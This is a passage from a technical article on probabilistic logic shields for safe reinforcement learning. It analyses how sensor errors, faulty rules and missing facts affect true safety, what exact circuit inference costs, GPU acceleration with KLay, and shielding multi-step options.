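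The shield also doesn't help the agent find a new route. If the learned policy puts most of its probability on going right and new lava blocks the way, the shield only redistributes that probability among the remaining moves. The agent could wander in front of the obstacle for a long time without dying.

### Outside games

The self-driving car used to introduce the method on AIhub is only an illustration. Venturato briefly describes a trial in CARLA, a realistic and widely used driving simulator, which is the closest to a real driving test. A shielded agent learned to drive along a simple road while staying in its lane and keeping to a safe speed. The shield used coarse facts such as "deviating to the left" to suppress actions such as steering further left. Venturato writes that the agent learned a safe policy more efficiently than with reward shaping alone, but gives no numbers and mentions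 no other traffic.

His group has also trained a version of YOLO, a common object detector, to recognize lava and monsters in MiniHack's images. Using this detector would remove the assumption of perfect sensors, but the thesis includes no results with it. Work on robots was still at the investigation stage in December 2025.

Other researchers have combined logic and reinforcement learning for driving. For example, Sharifi, Yildirim and Fallah (2023) added first-order logic rules to a deep reinforcement learning agent. Their technique is different, so its results are not evidence about probabilistic logic shields.

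No one seems to have published measurements of a probabilistic logic shield on a physical robot or in a realistic driving simulator. The newest experiments from Leuven, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, use a city simulated as a grid world, with correct rules and noise-free sensors.

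## Errors in the safety model: wrong readings, wrong rules and missing facts

The proof that shielding never makes a policy less safe uses the safety model's own estimates to measure the safety of both the shielded and unshielded policies, so it doesn't establish how shielding affects real violations when those estimates are wrong. A short calculation answers this for a single decision.

### From estimated to true safety

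Let $e(a)$ be the estimated safety of action $a$ in the current state, and $t(a)$ its true safety, the actual probability of getting through the step without a violation. The shield reweights the base policy with $e$, so the true safety of the shielded policy is $\mathbb{E}_\pi[e\,t]/\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]$. Subtracting the true safety of the base policy gives the real effect of shielding:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[e\,t]}{\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]} - \mathbb{E}_\pi[t] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(e, t)}{\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]}$$

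The averages and the covariance are over actions drawn from the base policy. If the estimates are correct, the covariance equals the variance of action safety, which gives the earlier formula for the gain. This result does not appear in the papers on the method, but it follows directly from the definition of the shielded policy.

The covariance is a sum over pairs of actions:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(e, t) = \sum_{\text{pairs } a,b} \pi(a)\,\pi(b)\,\big(e(a) - e(b)\big)\big(t(a) - t(b)\big)$$

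A pair of actions raises the sum if the estimates rank the two correctly and lowers it if they reverse the order. A shield that never reverses the true order of two actions therefore cannot make the policy less safe, even if its estimates are far off.

The lava example shows how much the shield's readings matter. The base policy goes left, right and down with probabilities 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Suppose that lava really is on the left with probability 0.1 and on the right with probability 0.9, so the unshielded agent has a true safety of 0.36. The table shows what happens when the shield receives readings that differ from these true probabilities.

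| Reading on the left | Reading on the right | Shielded probability of going right | Estimated safety | True safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 (both correct) | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 (both halved) | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 (swapped) | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A reading of 0.5 on the right removes most of the shield's benefit, but the shield still helps because it ranks the three actions correctly. Swapping the readings makes the agent less safe than it would be without a shield. Two of the three pairs of actions are still in the correct order, but the base policy rarely goes left or down, so the mistake about left and right outweighs them. The estimated safety is higher with swapped readings than with correct ones, so it does not reveal the problem.

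The shielded policy depends only on the ratios between the action safeties, so multiplying them all by the same factor does not change it. For example, a program can leave out a 10% chance of engine failure that threatens every action equally without affecting the agent's choices. Multiplying all the *risks* by the same factor, however, can change these ratios. Halving both lava readings lowers the true safety from 0.80 to 0.48.

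An estimated safety of exactly 0 removes an action completely. If the estimate is wrong, the agent cannot discover the mistake, because it never takes the action and the shielded policy gradient on that action's score is zero. A sensor error blocks the action for as long as the misreading lasts, and a faulty rule blocks it until somebody changes the program. In the table's last row, this kind of error happens to make the agent safer, but it also closes the route on the right even in the one case in ten when there is no lava.

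The shield doesn't protect against an action whose estimated safety is 1. When the sensor misses the lava on the right, the shield slightly raises the probability of going right, because it still steers the agent away from the left. The safety term in training doesn't help either, because its gradient with respect to the score for going right changes from −0.17 with correct readings to +0.006 when the lava is missed. The agent then has to learn about the danger from its rewards, like an agent without a shield.

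The shield's safety estimates can be wrong because a sensor misreads the scene, a rule misstates what an action does, the program leaves out something that matters, or it treats related facts as independent.

### Misread scenes

Sensor noise was the original motivation for probabilistic shields, but researchers have hardly tested its effects. Only the 2023 experiments by Yang and colleagues used imperfect sensors on the Leuven method's own games, and those sensors were over 99% accurate on 100 validation examples. Debot and colleagues assume perfect sensors, as does *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* in its simulated city, LogiCity. None of these studies ran the obvious experiment of making the sensors gradually worse to see how quickly violations rise.

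An accuracy of 99% on 100 examples is also weaker evidence than it may look. Even a sensor with no errors in 100 independent trials could have a true error rate of up to 3%, at 95% confidence. Accuracy also combines missed hazards and false alarms, which have very different consequences. In Stars, the training pictures had 30 fires on 225 cells. If the 100 validation pictures were similar and each tested four readings, only about 53 of the 400 readings would have involved a fire. Three errors would still leave the accuracy above 99%, but if all three were missed fires, the sensor would be missing about 6% of them.

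The sensors seem to have performed better than that during play. In Stars 1 with noisy readings, the agent with the rejection-based shield had a violation score of 0.00, which means fewer than 75 deaths in 600,000 steps, while the unshielded agent died about 13,500 times. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how the shield would perform with a camera that misses one obstacle in twenty.

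Errors can also repeat. A frozen network gives the same output for the same image, so if it misses a patch of lava once, it will miss it again whenever the agent sees the patch from the same position. Taking a new reading at every step doesn't prevent this.

The safety loss, $-\log P(\text{safe})$, would be a poor signal for training the sensors, because a sensor network could lower it by predicting that there is no fire anywhere. ProbLog can pass gradients back to both the sensor and policy networks, and Yang and colleagues mention the possibility of continuing to train the two together. The sensors would then need a separate signal tied to what is really there, such as labelled images or a record of which actions ended in a crash.

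Two recent methods use labelled images to allow for sensor errors explicitly. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical technique that replaces a classifier's single answer with a set of answers. The method uses a calibration sample of images with known states to choose how large the sets should be, so that the set contains the true state with a probability the user chooses, such as 95%. The shield then permits an action only if it would be safe in every state in the set.

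If an unclear image of the lava scene produced a set containing both "lava on the right" and "no lava on the right", this shield would forbid going right. A probabilistic logic shield with a reading of 0.5 lets the agent go right 55% of the time. However, a large set can leave the stricter shield with no permitted action. Scarbro and colleagues suggest that the system should then abort or hand over to a human if it can. In their tests, a simulated aircraft using a camera to follow the centre line of a taxiway was less likely to reach an unsafe state with their shield than with one that assumed perfect perception.

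The calibration sample has to resemble the images the agent will see. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) point out that a new policy can break this condition by leading the agent into different states. In reinforcement learning, the policy changes constantly. The same objection applies to the Leuven sensors, which were trained on randomly placed fires and stars rather than on the scenes a learning agent encounters.

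Scarbro and Mangal instead estimate a separate error rate for each true state, such as how often the network fails to report lava when there is lava on the right. These rates don't depend on how often the agent visits each state, so a change of policy doesn't invalidate them, although new lighting or a dirty lens can. Because the data are finite, they put a confidence interval around each rate. During operation, the shield tracks every belief about the current state that fits the intervals and the history of readings and actions. It permits an action only if the action is acceptable with at least a chosen probability under every one of those beliefs.

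Using the history improves on a shield that looks only at the current image, because several weak readings of the same obstacle can add up to strong evidence. But the method needs exact knowledge of how the system moves, a finite set of states and observations, and enough labelled data for each state. The version with a guarantee needed too much computation for the largest test model, and a sampling-based version that needs less computation has no guarantee. Probabilistic logic shields are convenient mainly because they work without such a complete model, so an engineer who had one would have less reason to choose them.

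### Rules that misstate the odds

In Stars 2, the harder version of Stars, the shields' rules are imperfect even when the sensors are perfect, because the printed program ignores the one-in-ten chance of slipping sideways. With perfect sensors, the violation score in Stars 2 was 0.58 for the rejection-based shield and 0.42 for PLPG, compared with 0.89 for the unshielded agent. In the version without slipping, violations were near zero for both shields.

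With perfect readings, the program gives the shielded policy a safety of 1, which means no deaths. The score of 0.42 is probably a fraction of 15,000 violations, which would mean about 6,300 deaths in 600,000 steps, or one every 95 steps. This is the clearest measured gap between estimated and real safety in the work on the method.

Slipping is a plausible cause of the deaths. The agent with the rejection-based shield died on about 1.45% of its steps. An agent walking past a single fire has a 5% chance of slipping into it, so slips would account for all the deaths if the agent walked past a fire on 29% of its steps. Yang and colleagues do not break the deaths down by cause. The two versions also differ in how many points the agent can earn, so slipping may not be the only difference that matters.

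The obvious remedy is to put the slip probabilities into the program, but this helps less than one might expect. Suppose that the only fire is on the left, that the base policy gives each of the five actions a probability of 0.2, and that staying put never slips. The true safeties are then 0.1 for moving left, 0.95 for moving up or down, and 1 for moving right or staying. These figures follow for the two programs:

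| | Without a shield | Program that ignores slipping | Program with correct slip probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of moving left | 0.20 | 0 | 0.025 |
| Probability of moving up or down | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.475 |
| True safety of the policy | 0.80 | 0.975 | 0.954 |

For this decision, the correct program is slightly more dangerous than the faulty one. The faulty program gives moving left a safety of 0, so the agent never does it, while the correct program gives it 0.1, so the agent occasionally does. The correct program also lowers the odds of walking past the fire, but only by 5%.

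So accurate rules alone would not have made the Stars 2 agent safe. They would have to help mainly through training, by making the safety term favor paths with no fire alongside. In Lava Lake, Venturato's shielded agent had the exact slip probabilities and a large safety coefficient, and it died much less often than an unshielded one. But the Lava Lake agent also lost points for dying, which the Stars agent did not, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the rules.

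Outside a game, there are no settings to copy the probabilities from. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues estimate them while the agent learns. Their software counts how often each action leads from one state to another and puts an interval around each estimated probability. Every 1,000 episodes, it computes a new shield from the updated intervals. The usual version cautiously assumes the worst values the intervals allow. This shield blocks risky actions rather than reweighting them, and it judges safety over 100 steps by default.

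The method needs a finite set of states and a map of which states can follow which. It can learn how often the agent slips, but only if the map already includes slipping as a possibility. It works well when losing some reward to caution is acceptable. In a task called Gravity, where the agent collects rewards near a well that can pull it in, the unshielded agent's final policy failed in 99.2% of episodes. The failure rate was about 4% with a learned shield and 4.5% with a shield that had the true probabilities from the start. However, the learned shield's caution reduced the reward to 8.3 points per episode, compared with 19.9 for the shield with the true probabilities.

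Caution can also hinder learning. Before the agent has tried an action, the interval for its outcome is wide and the worst case looks dangerous, so the shield blocks the action and no data are collected to correct the estimate. Brorholt and colleagues address this by letting the agent ignore the shield on 5% of its steps and pick any action at random, a risk that someone would have to accept on a real machine. Even so, in a task about avoiding another aircraft, cautious estimates led to less safe final policies than optimistic ones. The agent found a mediocre route early, and the shield then kept it on that route because the alternatives were unexplored.

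A ProbLog program could learn slip probabilities from much less data than Brorholt and colleagues' method, which estimates each combination of state and action separately. In Stars the same slip rule applies in every cell, so every move on the grid helps estimate the same probability. A thousand moves would be enough to estimate a slip probability of 0.05 to within about 1.4 percentage points. This only works if the floor really is equally slippery everywhere.

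*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) also builds shields from sampled transitions. These shields permit exactly the policies that remain safe under the worst transition probabilities consistent with the data, and they become less restrictive as the number of samples grows.

### Missing facts in Car Racing

In Car Racing, the program leaves out the car's speed, and the rejection-based shield increased violations. With perfect sensors, its violation scores in the two configurations were 0.84 and 0.67, compared with 0.60 and 0.55 for the agent without a shield. PLPG used the same rules and sensors and scored 0.21 and 0.17.

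Often the omission just makes the shield useless. If a fast car has grass straight ahead but none beside it, no rule applies. The covariance is then zero and the shield changes nothing, even though braking is much safer than accelerating.

In other places the rules can rank the actions backwards. Consider a fast car in a left-hand bend, close to the inside edge, with grass on its left. It has to keep steering left to stay on the track, but the program counts turning left as unsafe and turning right as safe. The true safeties in this table are invented to illustrate the effect:

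| Action | Base probability | Safety according to the rules | Assumed true safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Brake | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Accelerate | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Turn right | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The base policy has learned to turn left into the bend and has a true safety of 0.69. The shield forbids turning left and spreads the probability evenly over braking, coasting and turning right, which lowers the true safety to 0.43. If the sensor were less certain and gave a reading of 0.7 for grass on the left, turning left would keep some of its probability and the true safety would be 0.58. But sensors with 99% accuracy rarely give such uncertain readings.

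The rules for Car Racing may also leave the car stuck. In the controls as printed, the two turning actions apply no power, so only accelerating can get a stationary car moving. The rules forbid accelerating whenever there is grass on exactly one side, so a car that stops half off the track could stay there until the episode ends. Yang and colleagues do not say how they calculated the violation score for Car Racing, but if it counts time on the grass, a stuck car would raise it considerably.

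They argue that an agent in such a game must be able to "act a little unsafe to learn". They say that the unshielded agent, ε-VSRL and PLPG can do this, while VSRL relies completely on its sensors. The first claim is convincing, but the second doesn't fit PLPG with perfect sensors, because PLPG then forbids exactly the same actions as VSRL.

The gradient tests suggest that the drop in violations came from training, because the agent that apparently used the rules only as a safety loss, without a shield, had about as few violations as PLPG. Faulty rules seem to work better here as a safety loss than as prohibitions, because an agent with only a safety loss can still take a "forbidden" action when the rewards make it worthwhile.

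A proper repair would need a speed sensor and rules that relate speed to stopping distance and grip. Hunt and colleagues' cruise control monitor contains such a formula, but it covers straight-line motion, and a skidding car is harder to describe. Whoever writes the rules would have to know the physics or measure it.

The LogiCity rules have a similar omission. On one of the two maps, the environment makes the agent repeat its previous move with probability 0.3, as a crude form of inertia. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* describes the rules as correct, but they treat every move as certain. The paper also tests a shield that learns from experience how safe it is to drive to the next junction. On this map, it had 98% fewer violations than the ordinary one-step shield when it learned its estimates in a separate training phase, and 75% fewer when it learned them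 alongside the policy. It learned the effects of inertia without any new rules. However, it still takes the safety of each single step from the hand-written program, so a misreading or a missing hazard would still affect it.

### Facts that depend on each other

ProbLog multiplies the probabilities of separate sensor facts as if they were independent. Pacman 1 has only one ghost, which can be in only one cell at a time, but the program has 12 independent sensor facts for the cells around the agent.

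Suppose the ghost is either two cells above the agent or diagonally above it to the right, and the sensors give each position a probability of 0.5. The ghost could move into the cell directly above the agent from either position. The program treats every cell that a ghost could reach as dangerous, so moving up should have a safety of 0. But if the two positions are modelled as independent facts, the probability that neither cell contains a ghost is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, so moving up gets a safety of 0.25.

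The program can also overestimate the danger. If two ghosts always moved together, so that both cells were occupied or both were empty, the real chance of danger would be 0.5, but the program would give 0.75.

ProbLog can express either situation. For a single ghost, the programmer would replace the separate facts with an annotated disjunction over its possible positions, and the sensor network would have to output one probability distribution over those positions. This requires the programmer to know how the facts are related. No one has measured how much the independence assumption matters in practice, and sensors as confident as those of 2023 would mostly hide its effect.

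Shields without probabilities can also contain false assumptions about which facts occur together. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pump in a mine. The pump has to run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because running it could cause an explosion. The engineer assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the specification requires the pump to be both on and off, and the shield's behaviour is undefined.

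When an event contradicts a stated assumption, their system, RepairRL, pauses the agent and uses *inductive logic programming*, a technique for learning logical rules from examples, to weaken that assumption. Another program then checks whether a controller can still meet all the requirements. If none can, RepairRL also weakens a requirement and builds a new shield. In the mine, at least one of the two requirements must be weakened, and a person would probably want to check which one, because an explosion and a flood are not equally bad.

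In tests on the mine pump and on *Seaquest*, agents with repaired shields followed the logical rules and earned close to the maximum reward. The repair method needs an initial specification from an expert and correct true-or-false labels for every state, so it doesn't handle sensor noise. It also reacts only after an assumption has failed.

Since ProbLog rules are logic programs, a similar technique might repair them. But a ProbLog shield doesn't list its assumptions separately, so its user would have to detect a faulty rule from the violations, for instance by checking whether one in ten steps with an estimated safety of 0.9 leads to a violation. A repair that only rearranges existing facts also could not have fixed the Car Racing shield, because its program had no fact about speed.

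## The cost of inference: compiling the program and looking several steps ahead

The shield uses the safety program's output at every step, so inference must be fast. More sensors and more detailed rules can make the program more accurate, but each added uncertain fact doubles the number of possible worlds. ProbLog avoids listing them all by compiling the program into a *circuit*, a graph of sums and products that yields the same probabilities.

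### From rules to sums and products

Yang and colleagues compile a small example in which the agent does nothing with probability 0.2, goes left with probability 0.6 and goes right with probability 0.2. A ghost is on the left with probability 0.8 and on the right with probability 0.1, and the agent crashes if it moves towards a ghost. This makes 12 possible worlds, and the agent is safe in eight of them. A circuit for `safe` needs only three branches, which feed into one sum:

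- Doing nothing is always safe and contributes its own probability, 0.2.
- Going left contributes 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, the probability of going left times the probability of no ghost there.
- Going right contributes 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.

The sum, 0.5, is the policy safety. The branch for going left leaves out the ghost on the right because the probabilities of the two cases (ghost or no ghost) add up to 1. A circuit saves work through omissions like this. A third direction with its own sensor would add one branch to the circuit but raise the number of worlds from 12 to 32.

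A backward pass through the circuit, the procedure used to train neural networks, also computes gradients, which measure how strongly the output depends on each input. The gradients for the probabilities of doing nothing, going left and going right are 1, 0.2 and 0.9, which are the action safeties. One forward and one backward pass therefore compute all the values needed for reweighting. For example, the shielded probability of going left is 0.6 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.24.

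This arithmetic is correct if the branches of a sum are never true together and the factors of a product share no uncertain facts. The driving example shows why the first requirement matters. Accelerating is safe if there is no obstacle (probability 0.2) or if `hit` is false (0.1). Adding the two gives 0.3, which double-counts the world where both hold. The compiler has to rewrite the condition as "no obstacle, or an obstacle but no hit", which gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. Separating the cases is easy with two facts, but it can be very hard when hundreds of conditions share the same facts.

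The shape of the circuit depends only on the rules. The sensor readings and the policy's probabilities are numbers fed in at the bottom, so ProbLog can compile the program once, before training, and reuse the circuit at every step.

### Why compilation does not remove the difficulty

Exact inference in ProbLog is *#P-complete* (pronounced "sharp-P complete"), as Yang and colleagues note. The class #P contains counting problems, such as counting the ways to make a logical formula true. If every uncertain fact has a probability of 0.5, all worlds are equally likely, and the probability of `safe` is the number of safe worlds divided by the total. An algorithm that computed such probabilities quickly for every program could therefore count the solutions of any logical formula, and so determine whether it has any, which is an NP-complete problem. No known algorithm is fast in every case, and finding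 one would prove that P equals NP.

Inference on a compiled circuit takes time linear in the circuit's size, but the circuit can be exponentially larger than the program. Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a related kind of circuit to exclude infeasible actions. They write that its size grows exponentially with the number of propositions and constraints, but that compilation is "a one-time offline cost". Compilation does happen only once, but the agent has to evaluate the circuit repeatedly, and each evaluation is slow if the circuit is large.

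### Looking ahead in Pacman

Yang and colleagues measured the computation required in Pacman by varying the safety horizon, the number of future steps the shield considers. A longer horizon requires sensors for more distant cells.

| Steps ahead | Sensors | Circuit size | Compilation (seconds) | Evaluation (seconds) | Return | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
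| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 1.70 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 15.94 | 27.39 | not trained | not trained |

Evaluation time is linear in circuit size, at roughly 70 to 90 microseconds per unit at every horizon. But the circuit grows quickly, by factors of about 9, 8 and then 45 from one horizon to the next. At four steps, a single evaluation takes longer than compilation, so compiling only once no longer saves much.

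Looking further ahead made the agent safer. The experiment probably used Pacman 1 with perfect sensors, because the return and violation scores for two steps match those of PLPG in that setting. If so, a violation score of 1 means 7,000 violations, and ghosts would have caught the agent about 5,700 times with a one-step shield, 4,600 with two steps and 4,000 with three, compared with 6,400 without a shield. The three-step agent still died about once every 150 steps. The improvement from two steps to three is small enough that chance could explain part of it.

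The circuit's growth is surprising for this program. Under the simple movement rules of the printed two-step version, an action is safe exactly when no ghost starts within two moves of the agent's new position. Because the program treats the sensors as independent, the probability that an action is safe is a single product, with 12 factors for staying put and seven for each of the four moves. Computing the policy safety this way takes about 44 additions and multiplications, but the compiled circuit has a size of 1,073. If the longer programs follow the same pattern, four steps would need about 170 operations, compared with a circuit size of 373,676.

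Yang and colleagues do not define circuit size, but a different way of counting is unlikely to explain such a gap. ProbLog's general-purpose compiler apparently produced circuits far larger than necessary. The table therefore shows how much computation their software needed, and the same look-ahead might have needed little with a better encoding.

The shortcut works only because the rules are so crude, and crude rules also limit the benefit of looking further ahead. If its rules followed the same pattern, a four-step shield would count all five actions as unsafe whenever a ghost was within three cells, so it would not separate good escapes from bad ones. A better program would give probabilities for the ghosts' moves and let the agent react to them. The safety of each action could then no longer be computed as a single product, and the circuit might have to be large.

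### How long a training run would take

The evaluation times do not translate directly into training times, because Yang and colleagues do not say whether one evaluation covers a single state or a batch of states, or whether it includes gradients. They ran the experiments on ordinary processors (Intel Xeon E3-1225). With 600,000 training steps and 15 passes over the data in batches of 512, the time spent on the circuit would be roughly as follows:

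| | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting, one evaluation per step | 1.7 hours | 13 hours | 4.6 days | 190 days |
| Updates, one evaluation per batch | 3 minutes | 23 minutes | 3.2 hours | 5.6 days |
| Updates, one evaluation per state | 25 hours | 8.3 days | 69 days | 7.8 years |

The last row is hard to believe, since Yang and colleagues trained dozens of agents with the two-step shield. But even if an evaluation covers a whole batch, acting may be slow. The agent acts on one state at a time, and if visiting the circuit's nodes takes up most of the evaluation, evaluating one state takes nearly as long as evaluating 512. Either way, slow evaluation would explain why they did not train a four-step agent. A delay of several seconds per decision would also rule out using the shield on a moving car.

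The software could avoid some of this work by computing action safety once per step and reusing it in all 15 passes, since action safety does not depend on the policy. With one ghost and perfect sensors, it could compute every case in advance. The ghost is either in one of the 40 cells or out of range, so there are 41 possible inputs, which would take about 19 minutes at 27 seconds each. Noisy sensors rule this out because their readings can take any value between 0 and 1.

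### What makes a circuit large

In Pacman, the amount of computation depends mainly on the safety horizon. A longer horizon requires more sensors, although the number of cells within $N$ moves, $2N(N+1)$, grows only quadratically. The compiler also has to relate more positions and times to each other.

The computation needed for inference depends on how the rules combine the facts, so the number of sensors alone predicts it poorly. Monster Room has 17 sensor values, more than the two-step Pacman shield, yet Venturato trained an agent there for 100,000 steps. The compiler can keep facts that affect separate actions in separate branches, as in Stars, but it must distinguish many more cases when facts affect each other.

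Extra objects increase the computation if the program contains facts about each object. They add none if the program contains facts about each cell, so Pacman's shield is the same size for one ghost as for two. An extra action adds a branch to a one-step program. In a program that plans several actions ahead, the number of action sequences can grow exponentially with the number of steps. For example, five actions over four steps make 625 sequences.

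The size of the policy network has no effect on the circuit, which receives only the network's action probabilities. An engineer can replace a small network with one a thousand times larger without recompiling the circuit, although the larger network will take longer to run.

### The restriction to discrete actions

The circuit needs a branch for each action, so the method requires a finite list of actions. With the five fixed actions in Car Racing, the car could steer fully left, fully right or not at all, and couldn't brake and steer at the same time. Finer control quickly makes this list unwieldy, since ten settings for each of the game's three controls would make 1,000 actions.

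With a continuous action, the sum over actions becomes an integral. Suppose the policy draws a steering angle from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2, and any angle below −0.2 takes the car off the track if there is grass on the left. The policy chooses such an angle 16% of the time. If the sensor reports grass with probability 0.7, the policy safety is 1 − 0.7 × 0.16 = 0.89. Shielding multiplies the probability density below −0.2 by 0.3/0.89 and the rest by 1/0.89, which lowers the chance of a sharp left turn from 16% to about 5%.

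This example is easy because it has one control and one threshold. With several controls and curved boundaries, the integral usually has no exact formula. Yang and colleagues leave continuous actions to future work and point to an extension of probabilistic logic programming by Davide Nitti and colleagues (2016). Venturato describes a newer extension, DeepSeaProbLog, in which a neural network can set the mean and spread of a continuous variable and rules can contain comparisons such as `temperature > 20`. His shields still use discrete actions. Other researchers have designed shields for continuous control.

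### Faster circuits with KLay

The usual software visits a circuit's nodes one at a time, which makes poor use of a graphics processor (GPU), which can do thousands of calculations at once. *KLay* (Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) instead sorts the nodes into layers, so that each layer depends only on the one before it. Where a value has to skip a layer, KLay adds a node that passes it on. It also merges duplicate parts of the circuit. A GPU can then compute a whole layer at once, for many states in parallel.

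KLay was compared with node-by-node evaluation on four standard tasks that combine neural networks with logic. The times are in milliseconds and cover one forward and one backward pass over a batch of 128 examples.

| Task | Nodes in original circuit | Nodes in KLay | Node by node, CPU | KLay, CPU | KLay, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, 4×4 | 2,408 | 3,926 | 17.35 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Paths on a 4×4 grid | 6,610 | 6,590 | 46.12 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
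| Classification in a hierarchy | 9,730 | 26,306 | 127.00 | 1.41 | 1.03 |
| Paths on a 12×12 *Warcraft* map | 1,110,234 | 1,155,063 | 11,484.53 | 18.55 | 1.59 |

On the *Warcraft* task, KLay on a GPU was about 7,200 times as fast as node-by-node evaluation on a CPU. The node-by-node method was even slower on the GPU, at 18,931 milliseconds. KLay's speedup was much smaller for small circuits, about 38-fold for Sudoku. KLay also moved the bottleneck from the circuit to the neural network that feeds it. The *Warcraft* circuit took 47 times as long as the network on a CPU, but less than a tenth as long as the network with KLay.

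The four-step Pacman circuit is about a third of the size of the *Warcraft* one, so KLay could probably evaluate it in milliseconds, which would make the four-step agent trainable. No one seems to have repeated the Pacman experiment with KLay. The MiniHack software uses KLay to run ProbLog in batches on a GPU, but Venturato compares its agents by training steps rather than running time.

Circuits can still grow exponentially with KLay, because it starts from a circuit that a compiler has already built. On these four tasks, KLay's version has about as many nodes as the original or more. In another of Maene and colleagues' tests, a network adds numbers shown as images of handwritten digits. The KLay circuit has 776 nodes for one-digit numbers, 12,660 for two-digit numbers and 1,015,867 for three-digit numbers.

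Over the measured range, the speed-up grows with the size of the circuit. An epoch of training on the addition task took about 1.25 seconds for both one-digit and two-digit numbers, although the second circuit is 16 times as large. As long as the GPU has spare capacity, extra nodes in a layer add almost no time. Once that capacity is used up, time should again grow in proportion to the circuit. At the growth rates in the Pacman table, a 7,200-fold speed-up would allow only two to four more steps of look-ahead, and the compiler would still have to build the larger circuits first.

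### Approximate answers

A more radical remedy is to give up exact probabilities. A compiler can stop early and produce a circuit that covers only some of the safe worlds, which gives a lower bound on the probability of safety. Dierckx warns in *Rule Induction and Approximate Symbolic Guidance in Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) that the gradients of this bound can differ greatly from the true ones.

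The small ghost example shows how this could affect a shield. If the compiler stops before it reaches the branch for going right, the circuit gives a policy safety of 0.32, a lower bound on the true value of 0.5. But it also gives going right an action safety of 0, when the true value is 0.9. The shield would then forbid this fairly safe move and shift its probability to doing nothing and to going left, which is much more dangerous. The shielded policy would have a true safety of 0.70, compared with 0.77 under exact inference. Using lower bounds can therefore make the shielded policy less safe, because the shield reweights actions by their relative safety.

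Dierckx's method, LUBAC, adds a second circuit that gives an upper bound. In the example, a circuit that covered only the crash on the left would give an upper bound of 0.52 on the policy safety. Dierckx trains with both circuits and proves bounds on the gradient error. The method is meant for training neural networks under complex logical constraints in general. A shield would need good bounds on the safety of every action, including those the policy rarely takes.

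Venturato proposes sampling instead, arguing that the exact method does not scale to guarantees over several steps because inference is #P-hard. His *relational neurosymbolic Markov models* follow a set of sampled states forward in time and compute exactly only the parts of the problem where this takes little compute. In tests on generating images of a simple game, one forward and backward pass over a batch of ten-step sequences took about 0.25 seconds. An earlier exact system failed to finish a single ten-step sequence within six hours, even on a three-by-three grid.

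He plans to use these models as multi-step shields but has not yet reported results. The models could miss rare dangers. If a crash has a probability of 1%, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 independent samples contains it, and the shield would then treat the action as perfectly safe. More samples reduce this risk but take more time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* learns the safety of longer behaviours from the one-step probabilities that the shield already computes, so it does not need to look ahead in the program or do any further logical inference.

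## Safety over longer horizons: learning how safe a whole behaviour is

The basic shield evaluates safety one step at a time, but small risks add up over many steps. If each step is independently safe with probability 0.99, the agent completes 100 steps without a violation with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. To raise that probability to 0.99, each step would have to be safe with probability of about 0.9999.

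A safe step can also lead to a state with no safe way out. Accelerating towards a green light is safe now, but it may leave the car too little room to stop once the light turns red. Suppose an agent can go left, which carries a 10% risk now and none afterwards, or right, which carries no risk now but is certain to be fatal at the next step. If the base policy gives each action a probability of 0.5, the agent survives both steps 45% of the time. The one-step shield favours going right because its first step is safer, and survival falls to 43%. Yang and colleagues' proof that shielding never lowers the estimated safety still holds, because it covers only the next step.

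A ProbLog program can model events further ahead, but its circuit can quickly become too large to evaluate. Researchers at KU Leuven have since tried two other methods: learning the safety of longer behaviours from experience, and sampling possible futures.

### The safety of an option

An *option* is a behaviour lasting several steps that the agent chooses as a single decision. It has three parts: the set of states in which it can start, a policy $\pi_o$ that picks the individual actions, and a function $\beta_o(s)$ that gives the probability that the option ends on reaching state $s$. A high-level policy $\Pi(o \mid s)$ chooses an option, and the agent then follows $\pi_o$ until the option ends. Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced this framework in 1999.

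*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, by Gian Luca Ascari and colleagues, applies the probabilistic logic shield to options. The method, POS for short, defines the safety of an option as the expected product of the action safeties along the way:

$$P(\text{safe} \mid s, o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{t=0}^{T_o - 1} P(\text{safe} \mid s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $T_o$ is the number of steps the option takes, and the average is over everything that might happen while it runs. The shield then reweights options exactly as it reweights actions. When an option lasts one step, this reduces to the original shield.

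Computing this average directly would require knowing how the environment behaves. But the definition can also be written as a recursion:

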